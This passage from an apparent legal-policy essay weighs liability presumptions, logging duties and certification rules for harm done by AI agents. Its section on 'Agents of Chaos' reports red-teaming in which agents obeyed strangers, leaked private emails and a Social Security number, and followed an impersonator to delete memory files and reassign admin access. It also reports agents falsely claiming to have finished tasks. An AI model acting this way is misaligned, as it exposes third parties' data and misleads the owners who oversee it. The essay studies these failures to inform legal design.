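*Acting with AI* proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard of care for developers. A reasonable agent would ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, disclose the sources and uncertainty behind its advice, check regularly that it was still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs. The developer or deployer that controls the recording would have to preserve prompts, tool calls, approvals, permissions and the state of the system in a tamper-evident form. For example, each new entry could include a code calculated from the previous one, so that later changes are detectable.

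When logs are missing or selective, a court could shift the burden of proof and also infer that the missing records would have hurt the case of whoever controlled the recording. This inference would be similar to the one in the Future of Life Institute's model product liability bill.

An advantage of the standard is that a court can check for most of these features without judging whether a model's output was reasonable. Its weakness is that a vendor could comply by adding a feature that does no good, such as a confirmation box that nobody reads. The paper accepts that researchers still need to test such safeguards on users.

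The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies proposed a different presumption in 2019. Producers would have to build in logging where the logged information is typically essential for establishing what happened and the cost is proportionate. If the log were missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to it, the court would presume whatever the victim needed the log to prove.

The report illustrates this with two self-driving cars that "negotiate" which should enter a lane first, and then collide. The first car's owner refuses to disclose its data to the second car's owner, who was injured. The court therefore presumes that the first car signaled the second to go ahead and then entered the lane itself. If the first car had never recorded the data, its owner would still have to pay, but could recover the money from the producer.

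This presumption has the merit of being narrow. If the agent's permission settings were missing, the court could presume that its access was too wide, but not that the practice had ordered an attack on the clinic. However, the practice would pay first and then depend on recourse against the vendor, which might be worth only $2,400 under the contractual cap in the earlier example. *Acting with AI* puts the burden directly on the vendor if the vendor controlled the logs. That is fairer to the practice but helps the clinic only if the vendor is a party to the case.

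A legislature could combine the two approaches. The clinic would have to produce its own records, name the vendor and promptly ask it for the logs. If the vendor failed to provide them, the clinic could add the vendor to the case, and the court would presume the missing facts against the vendor. The clinic could still lose on its own evidence, but not because of logs it had no power to obtain.

Logging everything would go too far. The Expert Group would not require it for an AI-equipped doll, because recording children's conversations would do more harm than good. Dental bookings can also reveal something about a patient's health. But a log can record a cancelled appointment by number, without the patient's name or treatment, and that would probably be enough for this dispute.

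### Certificates and California's SB 813

A certificate would be an easy way to prove care, and California's legislators changed their minds about how much legal weight it should carry. As introduced by State Senator Jerry McNerney, SB 813 would have made certification by an approved private body a defence to claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Supporters, including academics and civil society experts, argued that independent specialists could keep safety standards up to date as the technology changed.

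The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) criticises the defence because it would have protected careless users of certified AI as well as developers. For example, a company might notice serious safety problems with the certified AI in its self-driving cars and keep the cars on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. The committee also expected developers to do the minimum needed for a certificate, and certifiers to lower their standards to attract customers. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier itself.

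The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the May 1 version of the bill, for which McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care. A claimant could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The presumption would have changed little in an ordinary negligence case, where the claimant already loses without evidence of carelessness. It would have mattered more alongside a law that presumed developers careless, because the court would then have faced two opposite presumptions.

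The presumption was removed from the bill. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which covers the January version, does not list it among the provisions. As of June, the bill would have created a state commission to write two levels of safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed a narrower version, without the commission, on September 9, 2026.

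The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), keeps audits voluntary and creates no liability solely for failing to meet a standard. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The law takes effect on January 1, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, but the state has until the start of 2028 to set criteria for designating auditors. There may be few useful audits before then. In a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, industry groups called the current AI auditing system "virtually non-existent".

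This version gives a better result than either earlier one. If the vendor's agent has passed a good audit, the practice can use that to show that it chose the product sensibly, but the audit does not show whether the practice then gave the agent an administrator's password. The clinic might also benefit, because the provision refers to an audit having taken place, not to a favourable result. An audit that warned about excessive access could be strong evidence against a vendor that ignored the warning.

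The Expert Group considered presuming that anyone who complied with safety rules was not at fault, but rejected the idea. It reasoned that AI changes faster than lawmakers can write rules, and that providers need to react to new threats before a rule requires it. The group preferred to help victims by shifting the burden of proof to defendants that had broken a safety rule meant to prevent the damage. Only rules adopted by lawmakers would count, so ignoring an industry standard would not shift the burden.

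### Rebuttals that are too easy or too hard

Suppose a hundred clinics bring $40,000 claims like this one, and sixty of the practices they sue were careless. The clinics have no evidence beyond their account records. The last row of the table is a guess at how a moderate rule might perform, since no court has applied one.

| What a practice must produce | Careless practices that escape | Careful practices that pay | Losses on the wrong party |
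|---|---|---|---|
| A sworn denial | 60 | 0 | $2.4 million |
| Complete logs that nobody kept | 0 | 40 | $1.6 million |
| Its settings, instructions and approvals, and any logs it can get | 10 | 5 | $600,000 |

A sworn denial, like the one Fairfax accepts from car owners, is too easy a way to rebut the presumption, because a careless practice could truthfully sign one too. This ease is a particular danger under Thayer's theory.

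If rebuttal requires complete logs that do not exist, every practice pays, as under strict liability, but only after both sides have spent money arguing about whether the practice took reasonable care. Practices could also challenge the rule under *Turnipseed* for denying them a fair opportunity to rebut the presumption.

A moderate rule would work better if the statute listed the records a practice is expected to produce. The practice could then ask vendors about those records before buying an agent, and a vendor that kept no logs would have a harder time selling its product.

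## Shared accounts, shared agents and chains of agents

A business that runs its own agent can usually collect the agent's settings, instructions and approvals. This is harder when several people share a login, when one agent takes requests from people with different interests, or when agents pass work to one another. If a provider runs the same agent for millions of customers, one customer's records may contain little evidence of what went wrong.

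### File sharing on a family connection

Copyright owners have a problem like the clinic's when someone shares a film or an album online. They can record the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection, and get the subscriber's name from the internet provider. But anyone in the house may have been using the connection.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH) restated its rule for file-sharing over an internet connection in *Urheberrechtsverstoß durch Filesharing* (2017). Courts presume that the subscriber was the infringer if nobody else could have used the connection at the time. The presumption does not apply if the subscriber had deliberately let others use the connection or had failed to secure it. The subscriber must then make reasonable inquiries and explain who else had independent access and could have shared the file. According to Künzel (2017),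 these can be friends as well as relatives. Once the subscriber has explained this, the copyright owner must prove who shared the file.

In the 2017 case, somebody had offered a computer game over a married man's internet connection, and the copyright owner sought €1,000 in damages and €368 for a warning letter. The man said that his wife used the connection every day and had denied sharing the game, and that he had searched the household's computers without finding it. This explanation was enough, and when his wife exercised her right not to testify, the copyright owner lost.

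The court did not expect the man to know what his wife had been doing online almost two months before the letter. It had already held in *Afterlife* (BGH, 2016) that subscribers need not document a spouse's internet use. But it had also held in *Tauschbörse III* (BGH, 2015) that subscribers must do more than point out that others in the household could theoretically have used the connection.

In the 2014 *BearShare* case, record companies demanded about €3,500 from a man whose adult stepson had shared music, arguing that the man had been careless in not supervising him. The lower courts agreed. But according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the BGH held that subscribers have to monitor or instruct adult relatives only if they know of a concrete risk, for example after receiving a warning letter.

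Refusing to name the person responsible is riskier. In the *Loud* case, one of three adult children in a Munich household had uploaded the Rihanna album of that name. The parents knew which one but refused to say, as The Local reports, and the BGH held in 2017 that they had to pay. The Federal Constitutional Court then rejected their complaint. It accepted that they had a right not to incriminate their child, but held that this right did not protect them from losing the case if they stayed silent (*Constitutional complaint regarding disclosure of family internet usage in filesharing cases*, 2019).

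A vague answer may not be enough either. When a publisher sued Michael Strotzer over an audiobook, he said that his parents also had access to his internet connection but gave no details of when or how they used it. In *Bastei Lübbe GmbH & Co. KG v Michael Strotzer* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that national law cannot let subscribers escape liability merely by naming a relative, unless copyright owners have another effective remedy.

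### Cobbler Nevada and the foster home

American claimants get less help. According to AIPLA's *IP Address Alone Is Insufficient for Copyright Claim* (2018), the company that owned the film *The Cobbler* traced a download to Thomas Gonzales's internet connection, which served an adult foster care home. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the company's claim and an order that it pay Gonzales's legal fees.

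The court reasoned that several people may use one connection, so the subscription alone does not support a reasonable inference that the subscriber infringed. The company needed to allege "something more" (Justia, *Cobbler Nevada, LLC v. Gonzalez*, 2018). Gonzales was also not liable for failing to police the connection, because the company had not alleged that he encouraged anyone to infringe.

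Gonzales might have won in Germany too, by explaining which residents and visitors had access. The main difference is that the company would have obtained some names and the residents would have lost some privacy. A rule like this can also encourage claimants to send demands in bulk. TorrentFreak's *Parents Must Identify Pirate Kids Or Pay Their Fines, Court Rules* (2017) estimates that hundreds of thousands of Germans have received letters demanding money over file sharing. If a lawyer's reply costs €600 and the claimant offers to settle for €500, an innocent person may well pay.

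### Five dentists with one password

Shared logins matter little inside an ordinary business, because the employer is liable for a careless instruction given in the course of work, whichever employee gave it. They matter more when the users are independent. Suppose five self-employed dentists share an agent on an account in one dentist's name, and each is equally likely to have told it to cancel the clinic's bookings. A presumption that the account holder gave the instruction would be wrong in four cases out of five.

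The German rule would work better. The account holder would have to name the other four, ask them about the cancellations and report their answers. An agent's account often keeps a history of its instructions, so the law could reasonably require more of the account holder than of a husband with a router. The account holder should have to hand over that history too. If it shows an instruction but not who typed it, the clinic still wouldn't know which of the five people was responsible.

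The account holder could have prevented this by giving each dentist a separate login. If separate logins were available and cheap, it seems fair to hold the account holder responsible when nobody can identify the user. *BearShare* supports the opposite result, but that decision rested partly on trust within families. Five businesses that share access to patients' appointments can be expected to take more care.

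### Borrowed servants

A different problem arises when several people are authorised to instruct the same agent. Suppose the landlord of a medical building runs one scheduling agent for all its tenants. A dental practice asks it to fill gaps in the diary, and a physiotherapist asks it to resolve clashes between patients' appointments. The agent combines the two requests and, though neither tenant asked it to, cancels bookings at the clinic next door so that patients can come to the building instead.

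Under the borrowed-servant rule in employment law, when a worker has more than one boss, liability depends on which business had the right to control the particular act that caused the harm. If a company lends a crane and its driver to a builder and the driver injures a passer-by, the lender usually remains liable unless there is evidence that control passed to the builder.

In *Standard Oil v. Anderson* (1909), the oil company had supplied a winch and its operator to a contractor that was loading a ship. The contractor's men signalled when to raise and lower the cargo. The operator lowered a load too early and injured one of them. The U.S. Supreme Court held Standard Oil liable because the signals informed the operator when to act but did not put him under the contractor's command.

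That distinction is hard to apply to an agent, because it receives both information and orders as text. The physiotherapist's message about clashing appointments could be either. It is easier to determine who decided what the agent could access and whose requests it would follow. Here the landlord decided both. A presumption should therefore fall on the landlord, who could rebut it with a log showing that one tenant had specifically asked for the cancellations.

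Sometimes two businesses share control of an agent. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's mate crawled through ducting in an English factory and damaged a sprinkler, causing a flood. His employer and the firm whose supervisor was directing the work were both entitled to stop him. The Court of Appeal held both firms vicariously liable and divided the cost equally. If the landlord and the dental practice had equal control over the agent, each would bear $20,000 of the clinic's $40,000 loss.

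### Agents that obey strangers

The borrowed-servant rule assumes that a worker knows who the bosses are. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, found that AI agents often do not keep track of who theirs are. They set up six agents on OpenClaw, the framework that Andrew used to get into his gym class. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, file storage and access to Discord, a chat service. Each had an owner, who configured it and could change its permissions.

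Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. The paper describes eleven main cases, which show that such failures can happen but not how often. The agents also had unusually wide powers, including unrestricted command-line access on their host machines, so a commercial scheduling agent should be able to do less damage.

The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, as long as the requests did not look harmful. A researcher told one agent, Ash, that a deadline was close and received a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher. Ash then supplied the contents of nine more private emails. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a Social Security number but disclosed it when the researcher asked for the whole email.

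Impersonation also worked. When a researcher adopted the display name of Ash's owner, Ash detected that the permanent user ID was different and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name. Ash accepted the name there, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and reassigned administrative access.

One agent refused to forge the sender's address on an email, and another refused to alter a bank account number in stored messages, but the agents' responses were inconsistent. Doug and Mira had the same owner and the same underlying model, yet when a researcher separately asked each to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. An owner who had tested only Doug would have had false confidence in Mira.

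The results make it harder to decide who controlled an act, because strangers sometimes controlled what the agents did while the owners kept the right to overrule them. In one case, a researcher pressed Ash for over an hour to leave a chat server. Ash agreed to leave, but agreed to stay as soon as its owner intervened.

A presumption against the owner is reasonable here, because the owner can restrict whose requests the agent follows and is far easier to find than a stranger with a false name. The owner should be able to rebut it with a log of the stranger's request and evidence of sensible steps to block such requests. For agents on Discord, Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions, which would partly solve the impersonation problem. An owner who had done this would have a much better defence than one whose agent obeyed anyone who wrote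 to it.

### One faulty update

Suppose a provider runs the same scheduling agent for 2 million businesses. In a normal week, careless customers cause 100 wrongful cancellations, each costing a victim $2,000. The provider then releases a faulty update, and the number rises to 1,100.

If someone was harmed that week, there is a 91% chance that the update was to blame. Presuming that each customer was careless would be wrong in 1,000 of the 1,100 cases, while a presumption against the provider would be wrong in 100. In a normal week, however, the presumption against the provider would be wrong every time.

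No single victim or customer can tell whether there was an unusual cluster of complaints that week, but the provider can count them, so it would make sense to presume the provider responsible until it disclosed the figures. If they showed no unusual cluster, or if the log showed that a particular customer had ordered the cancellation, the presumption could move to that customer.

Presuming each customer responsible would also be wasteful. If all 1,100 customers spent $3,000 each to prove they had been careful, their legal costs would total $3.3 million, compared with $2.2 million in losses. Most of the victims would then have to bring a new claim against the provider.

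Customers may also be unable to see what the provider has done. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked an agent called Quinn about the imprisonment of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. Quinn's reply broke off with the message "An unknown error occurred", as did its description of research on censorship in language models. The paper attributes this to Moonshot AI, which trained and hosted the model. Quinn's owner would have had great difficulty explaining the failure to a court from that message alone.

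The provider can fairly complain about the scale of its exposure. American courts can allow new claimants to rely on an earlier finding against a defendant, as the Supreme Court decided in *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979). If the provider loses the first case over its update, it may be unable to contest that finding in the other 1,099, whereas a win would not stop the other claimants from suing, because they had no part in the first case. Judges can refuse to apply an earlier finding where that would be unfair, for example because previous results conflict. A presumption increases the provider's risk, since the provider could lose the first case merely because the evidence was evenly balanced. A legislature could reduce the problem by sending claims about the same update to one court.

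A large enough flaw could also leave the provider unable to pay. If an update affected one account in 20 and each victim lost $40,000, the total would be $4 billion. Customers could cover what the provider couldn't pay, since each would face only one claim, but they would be paying for a mistake they could neither see nor prevent. Their insurers would get little benefit from spreading the risk, because claims would arrive from many customers at once. Compulsory insurance or a reserve fund for large providers would deal with insolvency more directly than a presumption against the customers.

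### Summers and the two hunters

The hardest cases involve a chain of agents. Suppose the dental practice asks its agent to win back former patients. The agent delegates this to a marketing company's agent, which asks a calendar company's agent to find times when the patients are free. Somewhere along the way, the request turns into an instruction to cancel their appointments at the clinic. Each company keeps only part of the record, and nobody can tell where the request changed.

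California's courts dealt with two older versions of this problem in the 1940s. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), Charles Summers was hunting quail with two other men. Both carelessly fired in his direction, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove whose gun it came from. If he had needed to show that a particular hunter had probably hit him, he would have lost against both, because the chance was 50% for each. The California Supreme Court instead required each hunter to prove that he was not responsible, and made both liable for the whole loss if neither could.

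Joseph Ybarra woke from an appendix operation with a lasting shoulder injury, and he could not say who had caused it because he had been unconscious. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), the same court held that the doctors and nurses who had controlled his body, or the equipment that might have injured him, could be required to explain their conduct. At a new trial, the medical staff who testified said they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury. The judge still found all the defendants liable, and an appeal court affirmed that result in 1949.

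| | *Summers* | *Ybarra* | The chain of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the claimant could show | Both defendants were careless | Patients seldom suffer such an injury if everyone takes care | Somebody's agent cancelled the bookings |
| What was missing | Whose shot caused the injury | Who did what | Where the request changed, and whether anybody was careless |
| Who had to explain | Two hunters | The people responsible for one patient's care | Businesses that may not know one another |

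*Summers* gives only a little support for holding every company in the chain liable. Summers had proved that both hunters were careless, while some companies in the chain may have been careful. Also, the larger the group, the less likely it is that any particular company caused the loss. If one of ten equally likely companies caused it, the chance for each is only 10%, and holding all ten liable would make nine answer for a loss they did not cause.

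The causes may also combine. Only one pellet struck Summers's eye, but the cancellations may have happened only because the practice made a vague request, the marketing agent paraphrased it poorly and the calendar company granted excessive permissions. All three companies would then have contributed to the harm, and the court would need to know which of them had been careless. *Summers* does not resolve that question because the hunters' carelessness was already clear.

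*Ybarra* is more useful because it required the defendants to explain what happened before anybody had identified the careless person. However, the doctors and nurses worked together and had all taken on some responsibility for an unconscious patient, so somebody plausibly knew more than they had admitted. The marketing company, by contrast, may never have heard of the clinic, so it could tell the truth and still be unable to explain what happened.

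Courts have been reluctant to apply *Ybarra* to strangers. In *Fireman's Fund v. Knobbe* (1977), a cigarette had apparently started a hotel fire, and any of four guests might have dropped it, but Nevada's Supreme Court declined to apply *Ybarra* against them.

California's Supreme Court found another limit in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, but she could not identify the manufacturer. About 200 companies had made DES and only a few were before the court, so the court considered it unfair to apply *Summers* in its original form. It held that each defendant should pay according to its share of the market unless it proved that it could not have made the drug her mother took.

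Dividing liability by market share would work poorly in the clinic's case. The drug manufacturers had sold essentially the same product, so a company with 20% of sales had created roughly 20% of the risk. But agents have different permissions and instructions, so a company that handles 20% of all delegated tasks may have had nothing to do with the clinic's. The method is more promising where thousands of victims lose money to copies of the same model and nobody can find out which provider hosted each copy.

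### Passing the claim along the chain

A statute could make each company account for its part of the chain. The clinic would start with the dental practice, if it could trace the request that far, or with the company whose agent made the cancellations. That company would have to produce the instruction it received, the instruction it passed on and the names of the businesses on either side. If it could show from these records that it had passed the request on accurately to an identifiable business, the claim would move to the next company in the chain. A company that could not account for its part would remain presumptively liable.

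This would require a record like the "decision-action lineage" that Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) describe in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. It is an auditable history that runs from the original data to the action and its effects, with an entry for every handoff between agents. Courts would need the underlying messages and commands, because agents' own summaries are unreliable. In *Agents of Chaos*, some agents reported that they had finished tasks when they had not, and one mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself.

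Long chains would often have gaps in their records. If each handoff has a 90% chance of leaving a usable record, a chain of five handoffs has a 59% chance of a complete record, and a chain of ten has only a 35% chance. The law should therefore require a company to prove only its own part. Otherwise a company with perfect records could lose because someone further along the chain had deleted theirs.

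Even with complete records, disputes over liability may be expensive. If five companies each spent $6,000 on lawyers, together they would spend $30,000 arguing over a $40,000 loss. A company could also try to escape liability by delegating to a business with no assets, so delegation should count as a defence only if the business it delegates to can pay or has insurance.

The practice that started the chain deserves less sympathy if it could have turned off delegation or limited it to approved companies. Shapira and colleagues show how quickly a problem can spread without such limits. A researcher persuaded Ash to adopt rules stored in an online document and later added harmful instructions to it. Ash shared the link with another agent without being asked. If the second agent had also adopted the rules, its owner might never have learned where they came from. It would be reasonable to presume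 the practice responsible for a chain it allowed without limits, and to let it recover from any company it later shows was at fault.

### Identifiers for agents

All of these rules depend on first finding at least one person. Several researchers have therefore proposed identifiers for agents, similar in purpose to Weinstock's dog collar. Shavit and colleagues proposed in 2023 that each agent carry a unique identifier traceable to a human principal, according to a survey of this work by Shapira and colleagues. Chan and colleagues want shared protocols that bind actions to an agent or a person, support incident reports, and help reverse harmful actions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, made agent identity a priority in a standards initiative it announced in February 2026.

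Digital signatures are one way to build such a system. An issuer, such as a bank, would check the dental practice's identity and issue a certificate linked to a secret key. The agent would sign its requests with the key. Before cancelling an appointment, the clinic's booking system would check the signature and save it with the request. If a dispute arose, the clinic could ask a court to order the issuer to reveal the name behind the certificate.

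The signature would be good evidence of the basic fact a presumption needs, that the request came from an agent registered to the practice, and much better evidence than the display name that fooled Ash. But someone who stole the key could also produce a valid signature, and it would not show who gave the instruction or whether anyone was careless. In the medical building, it would identify the landlord but not the tenant. In a chain, it would identify only the last agent unless every agent also signed its handoffs.

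The main drawback is the loss of privacy. If an agent used the same identifier everywhere, websites could combine their records and discover that the person who booked a fertility appointment had also asked about divorce and applied for a new job. The issuer could prevent this by giving the agent a different identifier for each site and keeping secret which identifiers belong to the same agent. But the issuer would then hold a very sensitive database, which hackers might steal and governments might demand to see. Either could endanger people such as journalists and abuse victims.

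A person who runs an open-weight model at home has no provider to attach an identifier, and can delete any code that adds one. Websites would therefore have to enforce the requirement by rejecting unsigned requests. Users of open models could obtain certificates too, so this would not require banning the models, but it could exclude hobbyists who lack the right documents or do not want to register. It would also not stop intrusions like the one at Hugging Face, because software that breaks in through a security flaw does not have to present a certificate.

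Websites also cannot always tell an agent from a person, because an agent using an ordinary browser may look like a human customer. A site that wanted to keep out unidentified agents might therefore have to ask everyone for identification. Weinstock's distinction between browsing and buying would limit that burden, because many businesses already ask people to log in before they pay or change a booking.

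## Effects compared with negligence and strict liability

Once a victim traces an agent to an account, the liability rule determines who pays for the loss and influences how many such losses occur.

### One agent under three rules

Suppose 10,000 dental practices each run a scheduling agent. A practice that takes no precautions has a 2% chance each year of causing a neighbouring business a $40,000 loss. Limiting the agent's permissions and reading its activity reports costs $400 a year in staff time and cuts the chance to 0.5%. The average yearly loss per practice falls from $800 to $200, so spending $400 on precautions prevents $600 in losses.

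Suppose that under negligence, victims can prove fault against a careless practice 30% of the time and never win against a careful one. A careless practice then expects to pay 30% of $800, or $240 a year. Precautions would cost it $400, so it skips them.

Suppose the law presumes that the practice was careless. Careless practices fail to rebut the presumption 90% of the time, and careful ones fail 20% of the time, perhaps because their records have gone missing. The practice would pay an average of 90% of $800, or $720, if it were careless, and $400 plus 20% of $200, or $440, if it were careful, so it takes precautions. It would also take them under strict liability, where it would pay an average of $800 if careless and $600 if careful.

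| | Negligence | Presumption | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost to a careless practice | $240 | $720 | $800 |
| Yearly cost to a careful practice | $400 | $440 | $600 |
| Does the practice take precautions? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Losses a year among 10,000 practices | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Victims who recover | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Victims who do not recover | 140 | 40 | 0 |
| Total cost of losses and precautions | $8 million | $6 million | $6 million |

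The presumption compensates a smaller share of victims than negligence does (20% against 30%), but it prevents 150 businesses a year from becoming victims. A drawback is that all ten practices that pay have been careful, since every practice now takes precautions. Strict liability makes 50 careful practices pay, but it doesn't require a court to call them careless.

The 30% figure is an assumption, but there is some reason to expect a low figure. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) finds that claims about automated systems often fail before trial, frequently because the claimant, like the clinic, lacks the evidence needed to reach discovery.

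Under ordinary negligence, carelessness would cost over $400 if victims could prove fault against more than half of careless practices. Practices would then take the same precautions as under a presumption, and careful ones would never pay, so a presumption would add nothing useful.

Ryan Calo, who expects courts to stay with negligence for AI makers, told Axios that it can still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. That is plausible for a large developer, because lawyers can spread the cost of experts over many claimants, but less so for a dental practice facing a single $40,000 claim.

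Calo's forecast about the courts is probably right, and it seems likely to hold for account holders too, unless judges extend employers' liability to them. Courts can already infer carelessness from some accidents, but legislators would probably have to create a presumption that courts must apply in agent cases.

### Presumptions that nobody or everybody can rebut

The result depends on the share of careless practices that fail to rebut the presumption, *a*, and the share of careful practices that fail to do so, *b*. Carelessness costs $800 × *a*, and care costs $400 + $200 × *b*. A practice therefore takes precautions only if *a* is greater than 0.5 + 0.25*b*.

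If nobody can rebut the presumption, *a* and *b* are both 1. Carelessness costs $800 and care costs $600, exactly as under strict liability.

If everybody can rebut the presumption, *a* and *b* are both 0. A practice then pays no damages whether or not it is careful, so none spends the $400 on precautions, and the 200 victims get nothing from the presumption. Under Thayer's theory, they could still try to prove carelessness in the ordinary way, which would lead to the results in the first column of the table.

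The formula also suggests that letting careless practices escape liability weakens prevention more than holding careful ones liable. Careful practices cause so few losses that precautions are worthwhile with *a* at 90% even if every careful practice loses its case, whereas with *a* at 50% they are never worthwhile. The main reason to protect careful practices is therefore fairness.

*A Theory of Legal Presumptions* (Bernardo, Talley and Welch, 2000) reaches a compatible result in a more general model. Strong presumptions in favour of defendants prevent lawsuits but encourage defendants to neglect their duties, and strong presumptions in favour of claimants do the opposite. The best strength for a presumption depends on how much the defendant's effort matters, what it costs to sue, and how much better diligent defendants are than negligent ones at defending themselves.

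That last condition matters for agents. Suppose careful and careless practices both fail to rebut the presumption 60% of the time because nobody keeps useful logs. If being careless costs a practice $480 and being careful costs it $520, practices will skip precautions, even though most of those that cause harm have to pay.

### Losses that care does not prevent

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. In the example, 50 losses a year occur despite reasonable care. Strict liability compensates all 50 victims, whereas the presumption compensates only the ten who happen to be harmed by a practice that cannot prove it took care.

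*Acting with AI* favours an approach based on the conduct of the user and agent, but accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence of that conduct is genuinely unavailable. A legislature whose main aim is compensation should therefore prefer strict liability to a presumption meant to let careful defendants escape liability.

Another option is a fund that pays victims regardless of fault. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes such no-fault schemes alongside tort liability and a third approach, which gives companies immunity in return for measures such as outside audits. Covering the 40 uncompensated losses would cost $1.6 million, or $160 per practice. Added to the $440 that a careful practice already pays, this comes to $600, the same as under strict liability, though the fund would spread the cost more evenly.

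Immunity would be riskier, because it could protect careless users of audited agents, as California's Senate Judiciary Committee warned about SB 813.

### How mock jurors reassign an AI system's fault

These calculations assume that a practice found liable pays the whole $40,000. Juries may instead divide the fault, and some jurors want to assign part of it to the software, which cannot pay.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to that part. Its 199 American participants, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, each judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping scam, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

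Participants first divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. The deployer was the company behind the system, like the vendor in the clinic's case, and the user was more like the dental practice. The researchers then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one. They were most likely to do so in the manuscript and deleted-data cases, where the deployer had contributed to the harm.

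In 71 of the 97 answers that blamed the AI system (73%), some of its share of the blame moved to the victim or the user. That figure overstates the shift, because a juror who removes one party and scales up the others in proportion increases every remaining party's share. After allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

Three participants who judged the manuscript case initially assigned 10% of the responsibility to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. If a court reduces damages by the victim's share, this division would reduce the damages for a $40,000 loss to $36,000.

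| What the participant did | Victim | Deployer | User | Victim's damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the deployer all of the AI system's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | $36,000 |
| Scaled up the other shares | 12% | 47% | 41% | $35,200 |
| Moved fault towards the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 |

In the last part of the experiment, participants learned how their percentages would affect compensation. Some learned rules with a sharp threshold, such as one that denies compensation once the victim's share of the fault reaches 50%. Only 10 of 258 answers under those rules crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. In a combined analysis, answers shifted slightly in victims' favour, by an average of 3.9 percentage points.

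Nguyen and colleagues conclude that jurors would rarely invent fault to compensate a victim. They propose letting victims collect their full damages from any careless deployer or user. This would help if the user had no money, but not in the 23 answers where the AI system's share moved only to the victim.

The experiment did not test a presumption. Participants knew what each party had done, but a presumption matters most when the jury cannot find that out. Unlike the participants, real jurors also hear witnesses and deliberate together. Even so, the results suggest that presuming the practice was careless would not guarantee the clinic its full $40,000, because jurors could still assign part of the fault to the clinic.

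A presumption against account holders might also encourage jurors to blame the user for what the vendor designed. A statute could reduce this risk by specifying which party the agent's conduct counts against when fault is assigned, instead of leaving that decision to jurors.

### Burden shifts in other fields

Courts have long experience with shifting burdens. Dickinson notes that res ipsa loquitur does this in many medical malpractice and product liability cases where direct evidence is hard to get. That is good evidence that courts can administer such a rule, but not that the rule makes doctors or manufacturers more careful.

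Germany's file-sharing rule and Florida's red-light cameras provide some evidence of how people respond to liability presumptions. German claimants send demands in bulk, and most ticketed car owners in Orlando appear to pay. Neither example measures whether people take more precautions, and even a fall in red-light running would reflect the cameras as well as the presumption.

The US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 moved in the opposite direction by requiring investors to make stronger allegations before their fraud claims could proceed. Bernardo and colleagues apply their model to the Act's effect on the number of lawsuits. The comparison with AI agents is imperfect because investors can often start from a company's public filings, while the clinic has only its own booking records.

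The prediction that dental practices would take more care is therefore based on the model's assumptions, not on these examples. A legislature could test this prediction by applying a presumption to business users for a few years and requiring insurers to report claims, settlements and precautions before and after the change.

### Careful practices without records

A careful practice that loses a case because it has no records has a fair complaint. In the example, the average cost is only $40 per practice, but ten such practices would each pay $40,000.

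The usual reply is that the threat of losing in court gives practices a reason to keep records. In *Presumption of Negligence*, Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2024) list this as one of three effects of presumptions, alongside changes in precautions and in how much people engage in an activity. They argue that lawmakers should consider evidence, by asking who is the "best discovery-bearer", as well as who can prevent harm most cheaply.

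However, the incentive to keep records may be weak. If better logs cut a careful practice's chance of losing from 20% to 5%, the practice saves 15% of $200, or $30 a year, so it would not buy a $100 logging service. A vendor could probably record the actions of all 10,000 agents at a lower cost per agent.

### Less use of helpful agents

Practices may also respond to liability by giving up their agents. Suppose an agent is worth $500 a year more to a practice than making bookings by hand. The practice keeps it under the presumption, which costs $440, but gives it up under strict liability, which costs $600.

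Giving up the agent is sensible if the practice receives all of its $500 benefit, because the precautions and remaining losses cost society $600. But if patients gain another $200 from faster appointments and the practice cannot charge them for it, the agent is worth $700, and strict liability leads the practice to give up an agent worth using. The objection is therefore stronger against strict liability than against a presumption that careful users can usually rebut.

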